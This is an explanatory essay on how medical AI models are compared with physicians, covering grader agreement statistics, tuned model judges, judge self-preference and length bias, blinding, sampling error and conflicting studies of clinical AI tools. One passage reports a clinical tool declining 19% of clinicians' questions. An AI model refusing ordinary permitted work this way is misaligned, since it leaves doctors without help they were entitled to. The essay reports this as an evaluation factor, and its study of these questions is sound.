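Models tend to give the same answer the same score each time, but that score may be wrong. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) ran four models five times each on 122 case summaries by medical students. The three larger models gave nearly the same scores from run to run. Even with the best instructions, the four models matched the experts' agreed scores only 60% to 77% of the time. They did better on yes-or-no items than on three-level items.

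### One sentence, two readings

Suppose Answer Y, the long reply about the sudden headache, also said, "The patient should be assessed in hospital today." The 10-point criterion is "Sends the patient to the emergency department now."

A strict grader marks the criterion as not met, because the sentence doesn't mention the emergency department and "today" allows a late-afternoon appointment, by which time the patient could have bled again. A lenient grader marks the criterion as met, because a clinic that wants a patient assessed in a hospital the same day will nearly always use the emergency department.

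| Reading | Answer X | Answer Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 24/35 = 69% | 25/35 = 71% | 2 points |
| Lenient | 24/35 = 69% | 35/35 = 100% | 31 points |

Physicians disagree most about middling answers. In ClinConsensus, the answers that divided them were often broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Part of that pattern is automatic, because the study measured an answer's quality from the same physicians' marks, so an answer that split them would score near the middle.

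### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of decisions on which two graders give the same mark. It can be high just because nearly every answer passes. Two physicians rated the next test that o1-preview proposed in 132 published cases and agreed on 113 of them (86%), but kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.28. Since 87.5% of the proposals earned the top score, two graders who gave top marks to almost everything without reading closely would have agreed most of the time.

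Many benchmarks, including HealthBench, use macro-F1 instead. Researchers calculate the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, once for the "met" marks and once for the "not met" marks, and then average the two:

macro-F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") ÷ 2

This gives the rarer mark as much weight as the common one. Suppose a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met and 20 as not met. Judge A marks all 100 as met. Judge B agrees with the physician on 68 of the 80 met criteria and 12 of the 20 unmet ones.

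| | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 0 | (0.89 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.44 |
| Judge B | 80% | 0.42 | (0.87 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.71 |

Judge A is useless, but it has the same percentage agreement as Judge B. GPT-4.1, the original judge for HealthBench, had a macro-F1 of 0.709, about the same as Judge B's. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another.

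### Physician agreement as the ceiling

A judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Agreement between physicians is still a sensible yardstick, but researchers usually treat it as the most a judge can achieve, since no judge can match two physicians who disagree. Suppose each physician is right about 90% of criteria, independently of the others. Two physicians then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, while a judge that was always right would agree with each physician 90% of the time. A judge that reaches 82% is about as good as a typical physician and could still improve. On HealthBench's physician-marked answers, according to *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B had a macro-F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against their colleagues.

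The calculation assumes that the judge and the physicians make different mistakes. If they all overrate long answers, they will agree more often without being right more often.

Comparing the judge with physicians is also fair only if both are scored against the same reference. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports a macro-F1 of about 0.85 for its judge and 0.756 for two physicians compared with each other. But the judge was scored against a final standard that settled the physicians' disagreements. Against that standard, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, so the judge was roughly level with one and behind the other.

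### The PrecepTron study

Most tests of model judges use only model-written answers, so they reveal little about how the judges score clinicians' answers. Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores from seven earlier studies, in which 11 physicians had graded 5,250 answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Much of the material is familiar: the published *New England Journal* cases, the diagnostic cases with the 19-point checklist, the management cases, the notes on teaching cases, and the Boston emergency patients.

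Buckley and colleagues had eight models grade the same answers using the published checklists. They counted how often each model's score came close to the physicians' score, meaning within one point on the Bond scale (for the journal and emergency cases) and within 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. The table shows the three leading models, a smaller open model called Qwen3-32B, and PrecepTron, a version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers tuned to grade like the physicians.

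| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Diagnostic cases, 19-point checklist | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Notes on teaching cases | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| Emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% |

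None of the leading models matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude matched them on the notes and the emergency patients, Gemini on the diagnostic cases and the notes, and GPT-5 on none, though it came within two points on two tasks.

Gemini's 68% agreement on the diagnostic cases makes its grading look better than it was. Its kappa there was 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the physicians, which suggests that the physicians' disagreements tended to be smaller. The physicians' figures come only from answers that at least two of them had scored.

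The three leading judges' average scores differed by up to 17 points on the diagnostic cases, but no judge was consistently harsh. Claude gave the journal cases an average of 71%, well below the physicians' 88%, but gave the emergency patients 82%, above the physicians' 78%. *MeditronFO* reports a similar problem on HealthBench. Replacing GPT-4.1 with a small Qwen model as the judge raised one model's score by 16.3 points on the full benchmark and 27.4 on the hard set, so no single correction would have fixed both scores.

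Such differences matter most when researchers compare a new model with old human scores. Physicians working without GPT-4 received a median score of 74% from physician graders on the diagnostic cases. Suppose the same graders would have given a new model 80%. When GPT-5 graded this task, its scores were on average 15 points lower than those from physicians, so it might give the new model about 65%. The model would then appear to trail the physicians by nine points instead of leading by six, only because its grader was harsher.

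### Tuning a judge to a panel

Buckley and colleagues tuned Qwen3-32B, adjusting its internal settings slightly by training it on physicians' scores for two to 46 cases per task. On the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement with the physicians from 46% to 61%. The tuned model, PrecepTron, improved on all five tasks and matched physician agreement on three, but it remained 15 points short on the management cases.

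Most of the physicians' scores were high, so a model could learn to give the usual high score and, like Judge A, still agree with physicians most of the time. Buckley and colleagues prevented this by repeating the rarer scores during training. Without that step, kappa on the notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although percentage agreement hardly changed. Kappa also fell on the emergency patients, from 0.68 to 0.60, even as percentage agreement rose. Putting a few scored examples into the instructions, a much easier method, improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

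Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to regrade the answers from five earlier studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. It reproduced the studies' main results, including GPT-4's strong performance against physicians in the trials by Goh and colleagues. It agreed less closely with the original grades for the emergency patients. PrecepTron scored o1 on par with the physicians at every stage, whereas the original graders had put o1 12 and 17 points ahead of them at triage.

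The reproduction is useful evidence that the method works, but it doesn't confirm that the original conclusions were right. Buckley and colleagues write that reproducing a study this way "does not independently re-adjudicate the underlying clinical judgments." PrecepTron learned from the same physician panels whose results it reproduced, so it inherited their preferences. If those physicians scored thorough answers too generously, PrecepTron will too. Buckley and colleagues suggest that inherited leniency may explain the doubtful full marks in their experiment with truncated cases.

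Researchers could tune one judge to generalists and another to specialists, or to physicians in different countries, and check whether a result holds with both judges. A judge tuned to the ten Indian dermatologists would presumably score the human treatment plans higher again. If a judge tuned to dermatologists elsewhere scored o3's plans higher, that would support the idea that local practice explained the difference.

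### Two physician groups and a strict judge

Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when the panel changes. Two groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 models to 250 ClinConsensus cases, with each group making 82,500 decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents. The other had 45, all attending physicians or more senior. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers.

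The two groups of physicians marked similar shares of criteria as met, 51.0% and 54.3%, while GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9%. GPT-5.1's macro-F1 with the physicians averaged 0.759, nearly as high as the physicians' with each other, so a judge can do almost as well as a physician on this measure and still give scores 14 to 17 percentage points lower. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.826 after training on physicians' decisions. Its training data included none of the 11 models' answers but apparently did include the cases and checklists, which probably raised its score.

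GPT-5.1's strict grading would shrink the gap between models and physicians. To set a threshold for their scoring, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 cases, and other physicians found that these answers met 34% of the criteria. The models therefore lead the physicians by about 17 to 20 points if physicians grade the models, and by about 3 if GPT-5.1 does. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases may differ in difficulty. Zheng and colleagues use GPT-5.1 as their main grader partly because its strictness makes the models' scores conservative. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it is unfair to them in a comparison with physicians graded by people.

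### Whether judges favor their own answers

A model that grades answers may favor its own, a tendency researchers call self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

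All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, and removing the scoring criteria hardly changed it.

The judges therefore seem to respond to the text itself. A model that treats a certain warning as important will include it in its own answers and reward it in others, so it favors its own answers without recognizing them. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other judges graded more accurately.

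Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for taste, but a model grading with them can still favor its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on HealthBench, using the majority vote of five models as the reference. When an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to pass it by mistake if the answer was its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear bias, and Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own answers. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points and was stronger on penalties and on criteria about communication and emergency referrals. In a separate test, a majority vote among several judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

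Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference in their three leading judges on four tasks and found no systematic pattern. This can be reconciled with the results of Ansari and colleagues, who relied mainly on rankings. Rankings force a judge to choose between answers of similar quality, whereas Buckley and colleagues compared average scores. In Ansari and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers about one place higher than other judges did but gave them almost the same scores as they did. One of Buckley and colleagues' tasks also had only six cases, too few to reveal a small bias.

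### Preferences for AI prose and long answers

When AI models are compared with clinicians, a model judge's preference for its own answers matters less than a preference for AI writing in general, which a panel of several models could share. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* reports that open models grading German clinical texts preferred model-written text to human-written text. Replacing the expert panel with a model judge reversed the winner in 41.7% of paired comparisons (margin of error roughly ±16 points). In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, older models from three companies all rated AI-drafted replies to patients above clinicians' drafts on all four criteria, but the clinician graders did not.

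Williams and colleagues found that clinicians leaned the other way, with 2.65 times the odds of rating an answer higher if a human wrote it. When models were the judges, the equivalent figure for answers from their own model family was 1.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.23 for GPT-5. These figures don't separate bias from quality, so the clinicians may have preferred the human answers because those answers suited Rwanda better.

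The judges in that study also agreed more with one another (average kappa 0.53) than with the clinicians (0.22). None of the five flagged demographic bias in roughly 3,000 answers, although the clinicians did. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped with that criterion.

Length is the most consistent of these influences. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. This may be partly because longer answers contain more useful content, but Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

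Some graders favor longer answers much more than others do. In Williams and colleagues' study, an increase of one standard deviation in answer length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, by 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since physicians usually write less than models, using Gemini as the judge would probably produce a larger AI lead than using GPT-5.

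### When blinding fails

Blinding is necessary because physicians mark answers differently when they know who wrote them. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that physicians who could see the source of each answer rated the AI answers significantly lower on accuracy, strength and completeness, and attributed this to bias from the source label.

Removing the author's name may not hide who wrote an answer. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared GPT-3.5 with physicians on 70 questions that a German hospital's drug information center had received. They deleted giveaway phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence," but their evaluators could still reliably identify the chatbot's answers. The evaluators strongly preferred the physicians' answers. They may well have been right, since GPT-3.5 was a weak model, but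 nobody can tell how much of the preference came from recognizing the author. In *Doctor AI?*, a clinician identified the AI's answers to four of five questions from older patients because they didn't sound like a clinician and included superfluous detail.

AI-written text is harder to recognize when the model is newer or the writing is more formal. *Confidence without consensus?* reports that eight urologists who read 60 research abstracts identified the AI-written ones 49.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But replies to patients vary much more than abstracts, which follow a fixed format.

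The best check of blinding is to ask graders who they think wrote each answer. When Brodeur and colleagues did this with their emergency patients, the two graders answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. One named the right source for 14.8% of the lists and the other for 2.7%. If these are percentages of all the lists, the first grader was right in about nine of every ten guesses. The lists that grader identified are too few to explain o1's lead at triage, but they show that a grader can recognize some of the answers and still have low overall accuracy.

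Graders can also respond to a text's style even when they are wrong about who wrote it. Buckley, Conci and colleagues showed five physicians 62 discussions of published cases, half written by their AI system CaBot and half by the journal's own experts. The physicians named the right source 26% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had evidently noticed a difference but mistook which style was the AI's. One praised CaBot's text for its "human speech patterns" and thought the human expert sounded like an AI. The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher on all four measures of quality, and hiding the author could not prevent CaBot's style from contributing to those ratings.

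Some researchers therefore try to remove the differences in style. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used software that displayed all answers in the same layout, and treated the version with citations as secondary because the choice of sources could reveal which system wrote an answer. A stronger method is to have a model rewrite every answer in a common style, as Sengupta and Panda did with the treatment plans.

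Rewriting can also change the content. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE in a primary care clinic, and raters compared 30 rewritten AI notes and 30 rewritten physician notes with the originals. They found one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes in the AI's notes, and none in the physicians'. Rewriting therefore altered up to a tenth of the AI's notes in clinically significant ways before anyone graded them.

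## From a score difference to a claim about clinicians

When a model scores 10 points higher than a group of physicians, the headline is usually that AI outperforms doctors. Getting from the score to the headline takes several premises:

1. The checklist is right about what a good answer contains.
2. Answers that score higher lead to better care.
3. The cases resemble the patients whom clinicians see.
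4. The clinicians worked under fair conditions.
5. The gap is too big to be due to chance.
6. The gap would remain under other reasonable checklists, weights and graders.

A claim about the test needs much less. "This model scores higher than physicians like these on cases like these" holds if chance can't explain the gap. It holds even if the physicians had no reference books, as long as the researchers say so. If the gap also remains under other ways of scoring, the claim applies to the task, not just to one checklist. The other four premises are about care, and testing more cases of the same kind can't establish any of them. Answer Y to the sudden headache scored higher than Answer X on the first panel's checklist, but following it would have been worse for the patient.

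Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what people take it to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for making bold claims based on exam questions, such as that a model reasons like a physician.

Even together, the six premises don't quite support the headline claim, because a written answer doesn't treat a patient on its own. Someone has to ask the model the right question, understand the reply and act on it. Researchers can only find out whether that happens by watching people use the model.

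### How much of a gap could be chance

Researchers usually subtract the physicians' score from the model's score on each case, then average the differences. Suppose the model leads by 10 points on average, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary from case to case, is 30 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the model scores lower than the physicians on 37% of cases. Medical educators call this variation case specificity, meaning that doing well on one case is a poor guide to how someone will do on the next.

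The 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data:

interval = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of cases)

| Cases | Interval for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | −3 to 23 |
| 50 | 2 to 18 |
| 100 | 4 to 16 |
| 400 | 7 to 13 |

With 20 cases, the physicians could be anywhere from 3 points better than the model to 23 points worse. The researchers would have to report that the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that 20 cases were too few to tell whether the two sides differ. Readers often misread this as showing that the two are equal. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many cases.

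In a test as large as HealthBench, with 5,000 conversations, a one-point gap would have an interval of about 0.2 to 1.8. The gap would be statistically significant, but probably too small to matter to a patient.

The number of cases can also be smaller than it looks. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but these are 100 consultations plus ten altered versions of each, with changes that should not affect the right advice. Wu and colleagues found that results on versions of the same case were strongly correlated, at 0.5 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that the extra versions add no information. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent cases:

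effective cases = tasks ÷ (1 + (versions per case − 1) × correlation)

With 11 versions per case, the 1,100 tasks carry as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues avoid overstating their precision by calculating the uncertainty from the 100 original cases. Treating all 1,100 tasks as independent could produce an interval only a third as wide as it should be.

### Clinicians are a sample too

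The interval in the table covers only the uncertainty from sampling cases. A claim about physicians in general also carries uncertainty from sampling physicians.

Suppose physicians' true skill on such cases has a standard deviation of 10 points, and five physicians answer all 100 cases. The cases contribute an error of 30 ÷ √100 = 3 points, and the physicians contribute 10 ÷ √5 = 4.5 points. The combined error is √(3² + 4.5²) = 5.4 points, which widens the interval for the 10-point gap from 4–16 to about −1 to 21. With 50 physicians, the interval would be 3 to 17. With only two, as in the emergency department experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the error from the physicians alone would be 7 points, and adding patients would not reduce it. Such a comparison can show that a model did better than those two doctors, but it is weak evidence about physicians in general.

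In their randomized study, Wu and colleagues accounted for variation among both physicians and cases by including a term for each physician and one for each case in the analysis. Many smaller studies account only for variation among cases.

### Beating the average and beating most

If eight of ten physicians score 70% on a test and the other two score 20%, their average is 60%. A model that scores 65% beats that average but scores lower than eight of the ten physicians. The claim that the model beats the average physician would be true, but it would mislead anyone who thought it described their own doctor. Clinicians can vary widely, as in the cardiovascular study, where their agreement with the committee ranged from 0.15 to 0.93.

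Researchers can report the share of clinicians whom the model outscored, but this figure can mislead when each clinician answers only a few cases. Suppose physicians' true scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's true score is 70%. The model is better than 84% of the physicians. Now suppose each physician answers only six cases, as in NOHARM's randomized study, and their scores vary by 30 points from case to case. Chance then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 12 points (30 ÷ √6) to each physician's score. This spreads the physicians' scores out, so the model will seem to outscore only about 74% of them. Few studies give each clinician enough cases to rank them individually, which is a good reason to report both the average score and the share outscored.

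### Scoring the same answers several ways

Researchers can score the same answers under several defensible checklists, sets of weights and graders to see whether the gap holds, since nobody can prove that one combination is the right one. This takes little extra work because nobody has to write new answers. The table shows the headache case scored with the two panels' checklists, two weights for the emergency referral, and the strict and lenient readings of Answer Y's extra sentence, "The patient should be assessed in hospital today."

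| Checklist | Points for the referral | Answer X | Answer Y, strict reading | Answer Y, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 10 | 69% | 71% | 100% |
| First panel | 20 | 76% | 56% | 100% |
| Second panel | 10 | 86% | 64% | 100% |
| Second panel | 20 | 89% | 47% | 100% |

Y wins five of the eight comparisons, but that count means little because it depends on how many alternatives someone thought to include. Seeing which choices change the winner is more useful. Y always wins under the lenient reading, but under the strict reading it wins only with the first panel's original weights. The winner therefore depends mostly on whether one sentence counts as sending the patient to the emergency department. Clinicians can sensibly debate that question, unlike the question of whether 69% or 71% is better.

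Wu and colleagues did much of this for the AI systems in NOHARM. Besides varying the weights and penalizing length, they left out categories of action, such as medication or counseling, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed. They also compared several judges, and the Claude and Gemini judges still rated OpenAI's models highest. A study that claims a lead over physicians should run the same checks on the physicians' answers. It should also fix the list of alternatives in advance, because researchers may otherwise stop adding them once the result looks good.

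### Two studies with opposite rankings

Rescoring can't show how the results would change with different cases or a different way of accessing the AI systems. Comparing two studies of the same question can help. In 2026 researchers had two studies of whether specialized clinical AI tools, which search medical sources before answering, give better advice than general-purpose models, and their results conflicted.

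In June, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone. They compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that on 500 exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On 500 HealthBench conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

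NOHARM gave the opposite result. The four clinical tools as a group outscored the four best general models, whichever instructions the systems received. The clinical tools' scores also fell less when Wu and colleagues changed irrelevant details of a case.

The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, explains how the *Nature Medicine* study reached its final form. The first version had no physician graders. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was the only judge on HealthBench, which OpenAI built, and another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. One referee called this "epistemic circularity" and thought that revising the paper bit by bit could not fix it. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the judge with a panel of three models from different companies. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's own GPT-based assistant,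 and had 12 physicians rate the answers without knowing their source. They now treat this part as their main evidence, and the general models won it too:

| System | Average physician rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview, the summary in Google's search results | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

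Individual ratings were noisy. Chance-corrected agreement between physicians on a given answer was only 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were by a single point. But each system's average is based on 300 ratings per question of quality, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, so noise probably doesn't explain the result.

### What could explain the reversal

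The way researchers access the tools may also affect the scores. Vishwanath and colleagues tested the clinical tools by hand in a web browser and the general models through an API, a direct connection for programs. A referee objected that the browser version may shorten answers or follow hidden instructions. The researchers replied that the tools offered no public API. Wu and colleagues obtained API access from the companies and also tested some products by hand. Every product they tested both ways scored lower by hand, though they ran the two tests at somewhat different times. Browser use may therefore have lowered the clinical tools' scores. However, the lower scores may be more relevant to doctors who use the tools in a browser.

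The timing also favored the general models in part of the study. They gave all their answers in February 2026, whereas the clinical tools answered the exam and HealthBench questions between September and November 2025. The difference in timing can't explain the physicians' ratings, because every system produced its answers for that part in February.

Refusals may explain much of UpToDate's low rating. It declined to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If the physicians gave every refusal the minimum rating of 1, the questions that UpToDate did answer would average (3.17 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81 = 3.68, about level with Gemini. Whether a refusal deserves a 1 depends on what answer the tool would otherwise have given. A refusal inconveniences a doctor, who will have to look elsewhere, but a doctor who gets a confident wrong answer may not look any further.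 OpenEvidence rarely refused, and its lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84.

The studies also used different scoring criteria. NOHARM's score depends on whether an answer covers the actions that specialists consider necessary, which a disorganized answer can do. The NYU physicians rated answers on four qualities, including clarity. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak (2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*) that an overall impression like this would favor general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

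A third study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* by Feng and colleagues, helps separate some of these explanations. It used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. Without knowing the source, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins minus its share of losses was 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each at about −2, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.

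So the general models and OpenEvidence each won on questions that clinicians had asked that type of system. Physicians may well use the two for different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the *Science* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study tested the systems on questions that users already thought suited one of them.

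But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and their physicians again preferred OpenEvidence, by 14 points on accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues found OpenEvidence about 25 points behind GPT on questions from the same benchmark. The model versions differed, but so did the scoring. Vishwanath and colleagues used HealthBench's checklists and a panel of model judges, while Feng and colleagues asked specialists which of two answers they preferred. Those specialists could compare the answers from the *Nature Medicine* study, which would show how much of the reversal comes from the scoring alone.

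Commercial interests complicate these comparisons. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, claiming that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after it declined. Eric Oermann, one of the NYU researchers, told Spichak that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company emailed the invitations, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It invited 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence also led among physicians who didn't already use it, but by a smaller margin. *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), a comparison by the rival company Doximity, found that physicians preferred Doximity's product.

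The ranking has probably changed again since. According to TechTarget, a later OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions of an exam set correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two questions fewer) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.1% (six fewer). The new model also led on NOHARM and HealthBench Professional.

OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam, then criticized the *Nature Medicine* study for using questions in the style of that exam. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly. Likewise, in any comparison with clinicians, someone who would reject a checklist if the doctors had scored higher has no good reason to accept it when the model does.

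### Do test scores carry over to use?

The clearest evidence that a model's score may not carry over to the people using it comes from a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave about 1,300 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots, all now old models, and the rest could use any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants using the models did so only about a third of the time, no more often than the other participants.

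Ram (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, reports the drop as 61 percentage points and attributes it to unstated assumptions in evaluations. One common assumption is that the model receives all the relevant facts. But a person with a headache may not mention that it came on within seconds, and may then misread a reply that lists four possible causes. The model's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so a harder exam would not have predicted the result.

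The size of the drop depends on the models, and newer ones are better at asking for missing information, but more than one study has found it. Harvard Medical School describes a test of four earlier models that did well on exam-style questions but worse when they had to gather the same information in conversation. Professionals lose some of the benefit too. In NOHARM's randomized study, physicians left good suggestions out of their plans.

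Studies with real patients are still few. Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, lists the main exceptions:

- Google's AMIE talked to 100 adult patients, and its diagnoses and plans were about as good as those of their primary care physicians. There was no control group, so the study can't show whether the patients were better off for it.
- A randomized trial at one eye center found that ophthalmologists made the right diagnosis 92.2% of the time with AI and 75.4% without it. This is a large gain in diagnosis, though not a measure of whether patients saw better afterwards.
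- Researchers have also studied a language model in use at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya.

A newer AMIE study still relied on actors, who followed scripts and communicated only by text, according to one researcher's comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2026). General-purpose models scored similarly to AMIE on one of its benchmarks, so AMIE's strength may come mostly from general progress in AI.

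Evidence on outcomes is also scarce for medical AI that regulators have approved. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials. Three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most of these devices analyze scans or signals and are very different from chatbots, but their record shows that companies rarely run such studies unless required to.

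Trials that measure patient outcomes are expensive because serious harm is fairly rare. Suppose 2% of patients come to serious harm under ordinary care and an AI system would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Studies of diagnoses or the quality of plans need far fewer patients, which is why most studies measure only those and don't test whether higher scores lead to better care.

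### What the comparisons are good for

Rodman and colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 for using human performance as the measure of medical AI. The case for this is strong, though limited. A model's score of 60% on a new checklist means little unless we know whether physicians score 40% or 90%. The physicians' score also tests the checklist itself, as the specialists' low score on HealthBench Professional did.

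Deborah Raji criticizes medical benchmarks mostly for the tasks they use. She told Science News that the further a test is from the setting where people will use a system, the harder it is to understand how the system fails. She and her colleagues also point out that tests built on physicians' knowledge leave out what nurses and other staff know. She wants researchers to study how hospitals use these systems, collect realistic questions from pilot projects, and have people deliberately try to make the models fail.

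Her criticism applies most directly to exams, where Rodman would probably agree with much of it. But adding a human baseline doesn't fix an unsuitable task. The generalists who served as the baseline for the *New England Journal* puzzles solved a fifth of them without any references, and we can learn little from their score about how they treat patients. A comparison needs both a realistic task and clinicians who do it under realistic conditions, and studies often have only one of these.

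Arjun Manrai, a Harvard researcher and another senior researcher on the *Science* study, wrote in *Nature* in July 2026 that medical AI has a measurement problem. After the *Science* study came out, he called for prospective trials that track safety, efficiency and cost as well as diagnostic accuracy. Topol quotes him as saying, "The science has reached a point where trials are justified." A large score gap that survives rescoring is a good reason to run a trial, much as promising laboratory results are a good reason to test a drug in people, but it doesn't justify skipping the trial.

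The main practical objection is speed. Topol notes that the models in a study are often out of date by the time a journal publishes it, so enthusiasts can blame any poor result on an old model. Topol replies that they should prove it by testing the new model and publishing quickly. Checklist comparisons could help. Once a trial has shown that a model improves care, researchers could compare it with its successor on the same checklist and run another trial only if the successor scored lower or people used it differently. This would work only if checklist scores and outcomes rose and fell together, which nobody has yet shown.

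People also disagree about which tools need a trial. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes. Responding to the same concern, Rodman said that OpenEvidence and UpToDate are reference materials, and that nobody expects a reference to improve outcomes by itself. That argument is fair when a doctor is checking a drug dose, since hospitals don't run trials of textbooks. It is less convincing when the doctor pastes in a patient's history and asks what to do, because the reply is a plan for that patient.
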